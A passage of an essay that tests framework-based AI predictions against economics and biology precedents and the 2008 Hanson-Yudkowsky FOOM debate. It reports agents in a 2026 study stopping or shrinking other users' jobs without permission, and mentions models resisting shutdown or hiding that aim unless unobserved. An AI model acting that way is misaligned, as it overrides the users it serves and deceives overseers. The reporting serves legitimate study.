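|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 |

The middle column assumes that larger errors are steadily rarer, up to the limit of 0.1. Buyers catch enough of the greediest machines to stop them from spreading, but if a machine makes 1% too many copies of itself, those copies pass 99.5% of the time, and its line doubles about every 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that some slightly greedy machine can always spread this way unless buyers' information is perfect. Human consumption again falls to zero.

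The proof needs the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If errors of every size up to 0.1 are equally common, as in the last column, even a 1% excess shows up often enough for greedy machines to die out. So Ely and Szentes's result is also conditional, and one of its conditions concerns the shape of a distribution that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out the developers who correct software, who made a large difference in the Price equation example. It does identify an easily missed weakness of markets, that prices may fail to stop a fault that is too small to notice and spreads by itself.

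### Agents that share a budget

Companies are already giving agents access to shared resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, cite a projection that one coding tool, Claude Code, will write more than 20% of public contributions on the software platform GitHub by the end of 2026. Incentives explain this growth well, but they explain much less about how agents treat each other once they are working side by side.

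Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, which is one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent. In one of their four settings, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 64% and 32%.

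Many of these agents did nothing, although economists usually expect people to overuse a shared resource because each user bears only part of the harm. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. Selfishness is a poor explanation, because an agent that never acts does nothing for its own user.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) points to a cause of underuse that has no close parallel among human workers. Copies of a model that read the same information tend to make the same choice, but a group needs some of its members to choose differently. In the tests, groups of nine agents built on the same model had eight jobs to complete. Groups using GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a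 different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Another of the models tested, Haiku, made the same choice in every version of the test.

Different models also behaved differently under the same incentives. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. This interference usually coincided with a better result for the group, though the users whose jobs were stopped might have objected. Paliskara and colleagues used another model to judge whether an agent had permission, and didn't check its judgements against people's.

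Some of the failures came from the software around the agents. In a setting where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but in many of them that agent ordered before the message reached it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46% for trying again.

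In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams at first succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator. Many agents offered a later appointment even when they had all the facts they needed. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending a call. With the same patient needs and clinic calendar, the teams succeeded 95.3% of the time.

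## How predictions from a single framework have fared

Another way to judge framework arguments is by how earlier ones turned out. Economists and biologists derived general claims about firms and animals from single theories long before anyone did so for AI, and one debate about AI is now old enough to check.

### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

Standard economic models assume that firms maximise profit. Surveys in the 1930s and 1940s found that many managers didn't set prices in the way this implies. Milton Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that it doesn't matter how managers think. The leaves of a tree spread out as if each had calculated where it would get the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations. Similarly, he argued, firms that happen to act as profit maximisers make money and grow, while others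 lose money and shrink, so economists can treat the survivors as maximisers. *A Tale of Two Classics* interprets Friedman's three examples as cases of genetic evolution, individual learning and cultural evolution.

The argument that capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility has the same structure as the argument about firms. In both cases, theorists predict behaviour from outside pressure, so they see little need to look inside the firm or the machine.

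Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made a weaker claim. A firm survives if it makes some profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist can predict that those still travelling after a while will be on that road, though none of them planned it. If the petrol stations move to another road, different travellers will get through. In the same way, an economist can predict which behaviour will become common among firms without assuming that any firm found the best one.

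Alchian also warned against mistaking survival for skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century might also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

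In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter objected to Friedman that bankruptcies alone are not enough for selection to favour a way of making decisions. Firms must also stick to it for long enough, and the profitable ones must expand. According to Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, Winter was trying to identify when competition would select maximisers. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) called the selection argument a "crutch" for theories that assume optimisation.

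Winter and Richard Nelson also pointed out that market conditions can change which decision rule is most profitable. Suppose one way of making a chair takes 10 kilos of wood and an hour of work, while a more careful way takes 6 kilos and two hours. Labor costs $20 an hour. When wood costs $4 a kilo, the wasteful method is cheaper, at $60 a chair against $64, so the firms that use it expand and buy more wood. If this pushes the price of wood up to $6, the careful method becomes cheaper, at $76 against $80.

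In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, firms that maximise profit drive out equally patient rivals that don't, as Friedman expected. But prices change as firms grow, so the economy can cycle forever without settling at the efficient outcome that standard models predict. Economists therefore can't use the standard theory to describe the long run in this model.

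Firms that maximise profit may not survive when they are large enough to affect prices, as Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*. Suppose two firms each make 4 units a day at a cost of $1 per unit, and the price in dollars is 13 minus the total number of units. The price is $5, each firm earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm makes 5 units anyway, the price falls to $4, and that firm earns $15 while its rival earns only $12. If the less profitable firm then goes out of business, the profit-maximiser is the one that fails.

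### Do accurate investors get rich?

Economists have similarly argued that investors who judge probabilities accurately should win money from those who don't, so market prices should eventually reflect the truth. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when this is correct.

A market is complete if people can trade a claim on every possible event. In a complete market, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two into a survival index for each trader:

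survival index = log *β* − Σ *ρ* log(*ρ*/*ρ*ᵢ)

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, *ρ* is the true probability of an event and *ρ*ᵢ is the trader's estimate of it. The sum covers all possible events and is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's ends up with a vanishing share of the wealth. For example, suppose traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin.

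| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| Mistaken, equally patient | 0.95 | 60% | −0.072 |
| Mistaken, more patient | 0.98 | 60% | −0.041 |

If the first two traders start with equal wealth, the mistaken one will typically have about 11.5% of the total after 100 tosses and almost nothing after 400. In the simplest version of the model, the price of a claim that pays $1 on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents and moves to 50. The third trader's patience reverses the result, because that trader saves enough to outlast the accurate one. The price then settles at 60 cents instead of the correct 50.

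Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy insurance against every event. Blume and Easley show that in such markets a trader's attitude to risk can also affect survival, and accurate beliefs no longer guarantee it. For example, an investor who overestimates the return on the only available asset may save more than a realistic investor and end up richer. In an earlier paper, they found that such investors can also keep badly run firms in business by funding them.

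Economists took about fifty years to get from Friedman's paragraph to these conditions. The later results are less sweeping but more useful, because someone applying them to a particular market can ask how patient its traders are and what they can insure against, which Friedman's version gave no reason to ask.

### Sons and daughters

Biologists have had clearer success with a theory of the same kind, which treats animals as if they were choosing how many sons and daughters to have.

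R. A. Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) explained why many species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females. Every animal has one father and one mother. If 25 males and 75 females together leave 300 offspring, the males average 12 each and the females 4, so a son gives his parents three times as many grandchildren as a daughter would. Parents that tend to produce sons therefore leave more descendants, and males become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the balance comes at two daughters for every son.

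However, equal numbers of sons and daughters in mammals are weak evidence for Fisher's theory. Half of a male mammal's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so the numbers would be roughly equal even if Fisher were wrong. A better test needs a species in which the mother can control the sex of her young, and a situation in which the theory predicts unequal numbers.

In some tiny wasps, a few females lay their eggs in the same place, and their young mate there before the daughters fly away. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, so a mother gains less from each additional son. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), W. D. Hamilton showed that if *n* females lay equal numbers of eggs together, the share of sons should be (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

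| Females laying together | Predicted share of sons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate with all the daughters |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |

To see why two females should lay 25% sons, suppose each lays 20 eggs. A mother scores one point for each daughter and one for each female her sons mate with. If both lay 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are a third of the 15 males and mate with a third of the 25 females, so she scores about 23.3. If both lay 5 sons, each scores 30, and either would score slightly less by switching to 4 or 6.

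The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* meets Hamilton's assumptions well. The males' wings are too small for flight, so they mate near the fly pupa they hatched from. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, which lets the mother control the ratio. This form of inheritance lowers the predicted share of sons when two females lay together from 25% to about 21%. Biologists found that a female laying alone produces about one son for every ten eggs, and that the share of sons rises as more females lay together.

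The theory also predicts what share of a female's eggs should be sons if another wasp has already laid eggs in the same pupa. Suppose the first laid 30 eggs, 3 of them sons. If the second adds only 3 eggs, they should all be sons, because there are 27 daughters for them to mate with. If she adds 30 eggs, 6 or 7 should be sons. These numbers don't follow from the general idea that animals are well adapted. John Werren reported in 1980 that second females do adjust their broods in this way. But Steven Orzack, who later criticised Levins, and his colleagues found inherited differences between strains of this wasp, and not every strain came close to the optimum.

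### A story for every trait

The sex-ratio work is famous partly because it succeeded, so we can't use it to judge how often such reasoning works. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that many biologists used such reasoning badly. Spandrels are the curved triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on arches has them, but mosaics fill the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect had created the spaces for the mosaics.

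Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing an animal into traits and inventing a purpose for each. If one explanation failed, they argued, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind and never asked whether the trait had a purpose at all. Biologists usually accepted an explanation because it was plausible.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of bluebirds by David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, and counted how often each male attacked the model and his own mate when he returned. Barash did this three times at each nest, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards. The attacks became less frequent, and Barash argued that a male has less reason to fear a rival once the eggs are laid. But the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing some males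 the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Like Werren, Barash started with a reasonable evolutionary theory and made a prediction that came true. But Barash predicted only that attacks would decrease, and boredom would also make them decrease. Werren's prediction depended on the number of eggs each female laid, and it is hard to think of another theory that would predict the same pattern. Biologists had also observed what Hamilton's model assumes, including where the wasps mate.

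An essay published by Evonomics applies Gould and Lewontin's criticism to Friedman. He told a plausible story about how competition would produce maximising firms, and many economists accepted it without asking what else could explain a firm's survival. Theorists of AI run the same risk when their framework can explain any outcome. If a model resists shutdown, they can say that it wants to survive, and if it accepts shutdown, they can say that it is hiding this desire. The second explanation might be true, but it needs evidence of its own, such as a difference in behaviour when the model thinks nobody is watching.

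### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected that an AI system would eventually start improving its own design and that its abilities would rise far beyond everyone else's within weeks or hours, which he called "FOOM". He based this prediction on a theory of optimisation that treated evolution, human thought and self-improving AI as processes that search for good designs more or less efficiently.

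Hanson relied on the economics of growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years under farming and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. These transitions sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 67. If the next one speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson therefore expected dramatic change too, but he thought many companies and AI systems would improve together by trading with each other and copying each other's ideas.

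Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI and that their ability doubles in the first year. More capable systems work faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If each doubling takes four fifths as long as the one before, the times add up to five years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), so in this model ability grows without limit within five years. If each doubling takes a quarter longer than the one before, the tenth takes about seven and a half years. We cannot work out which ratio is right for AI from growth economics or a general theory of optimisation.

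Much of the debate concerned which concepts to trust. Hanson argued that people can't reliably tell a theory that explains the past from one they have fitted to it afterwards, so they should use concepts that have already made successful predictions elsewhere. He said the concepts of growth economics had this advantage because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that people should ask where an abstraction comes from. He thought putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category called "singularities" almost assumes Hanson's conclusion. He distinguished grouping things by similarity from reasoning about causes. Someone who knows that hemlock has killed other people can predict that it will kill Socrates, but a biochemist who has never seen a case could predict the same thing from how a chemical in hemlock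 affects nerves and muscles.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both had a point. Testing an idea on farms and factories doesn't show that it applies to AI, so applying it there still depends on the bridging assumption. But the biochemist in Yudkowsky's example has studied many other molecules, whereas nobody in 2008 had studied a self-improving AI system or anything much like its parts. One reader also objected that Yudkowsky's own category, "optimisation process", was as broad as Hanson's. Yudkowsky was right to ask where a concept comes from, but he could not answer that question for his own theory by pointing to predictions. Ngo made the same complaint in 2021.

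### Scoring the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post, scores the predictions that Yudkowsky and Hanson made in their FOOM debate and in later exchanges up to 2013. It describes five of them as relatively easy to judge.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
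| Will AI arrive before computer simulations of whole human brains? | Slightly more likely not | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will it be easy to transfer what one AI system has learned to another? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one AI project help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

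The fifth question mattered most for what happened next. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. That might still be possible in principle, but anyone who relied on it would have been very surprised by how much computing power the largest training runs came to use. It doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Most of the progress came from running fairly old methods on much larger computers, much as Hanson had described.

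Hanson's economics helped him predict that AI would settle on a common design. New technologies often begin with many incompatible designs and later converge on one, as cars did, and most leading AI systems now use one neural network design, the transformer. Growth theory contributed less to his view of computing power, for which he cited experienced AI researchers who said that most new designs rearrange old ones. His economics also did not keep him from admiring Cyc, a project to encode common-sense knowledge by hand.

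The post fairly concludes that Hanson did "a little better", but his three-to-two score is weak evidence for his framework. Five questions can't split more evenly than that, and five coin tosses would split the same way 62.5% of the time. Like Alchian's coin tossers, a forecaster can lead for a long time by luck. The third and fourth questions are also closely related, so Hanson's three successes are not fully independent tests.

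Readers also disputed the scoring. Some would have given the third question to Yudkowsky, because companies usually train large models from scratch and averaging two models' weights generally works only if the models started out the same. Others replied that there are several ways to transfer what a network has learned. One reader thought it was most obvious that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI relatively soon and with very general designs, and that Hanson had been right to expect large projects, heavy investment and a lot of computing power.

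Other predictions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky later said that in the debate he had expected simple designs to work across many subjects, and that GPT-3 had proved him more than right. The post reports that a search of the text found only the related claim that a human-level system would be able to learn many different jobs. Yudkowsky had also argued that an AI system with the right design could do without most accumulated human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero supported this claim in 2017 by learning to play Go better than any human without studying human games, but language models count against it because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

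The author concludes that people shouldn't rely heavily on concepts that haven't yet produced good predictions, but five questions can't establish this as a rule. Yudkowsky's estimate of the desktop computer also shows that precise predictions aren't necessarily good ones. It was useful because it exposed a mistake in his picture of AI, whereas no outcome would have refuted a claim that intelligence is powerful.

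### What has happened since

The post couldn't score the main question, whether AI would improve itself quickly and in one place. Some of the relevant evidence available by late 2026 looks more like Yudkowsky's prediction than the evidence from 2023 did.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached the top level. The company based the estimate on its own records, including messages between employees, so outsiders can't easily check it.

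*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

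These findings support part of Yudkowsky's theory, since AI systems now help to improve AI systems. But the process doesn't look much like one program in a basement rewriting itself. In August, about 30,000 agents at once were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Running that many agents takes a great deal of computing power, and people still directed the work. The pace also roughly doubled over a year, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a decisive change within weeks or hours. He could reply that this is only the beginning, and METR's estimate doesn't rule that out.

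Hanson can point to the enormous scale of the work and to similar progress at other companies. However, he pictured an entire economy improving together, and METR found the acceleration by looking at a single company's unreleased models. Growth in the wider economy hasn't sped up by anything like a factor of 60. Neither framework clearly predicted the current stage of AI, in which large companies use AI to do research faster and people remain in charge.

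Recent forecasters also made mistakes, though they knew far more than Hanson or Yudkowsky could have known in 2008. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These numbers made it easy to see that the forecasts were too low. Hanson and Yudkowsky's general arguments about growth and optimisation, by contrast, are compatible with both a factor of 1.2 and a factor of 1.9.

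METR's estimate may also be wrong. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that the improvement might be limited to well-defined tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

Researchers can now try to measure the ratio that matters most to the 2008 debate, which is how much longer or shorter each further improvement takes than the last. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. People outside the two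 organisations must therefore rely largely on METR's judgement about whether the condition for rapid self-improvement holds.
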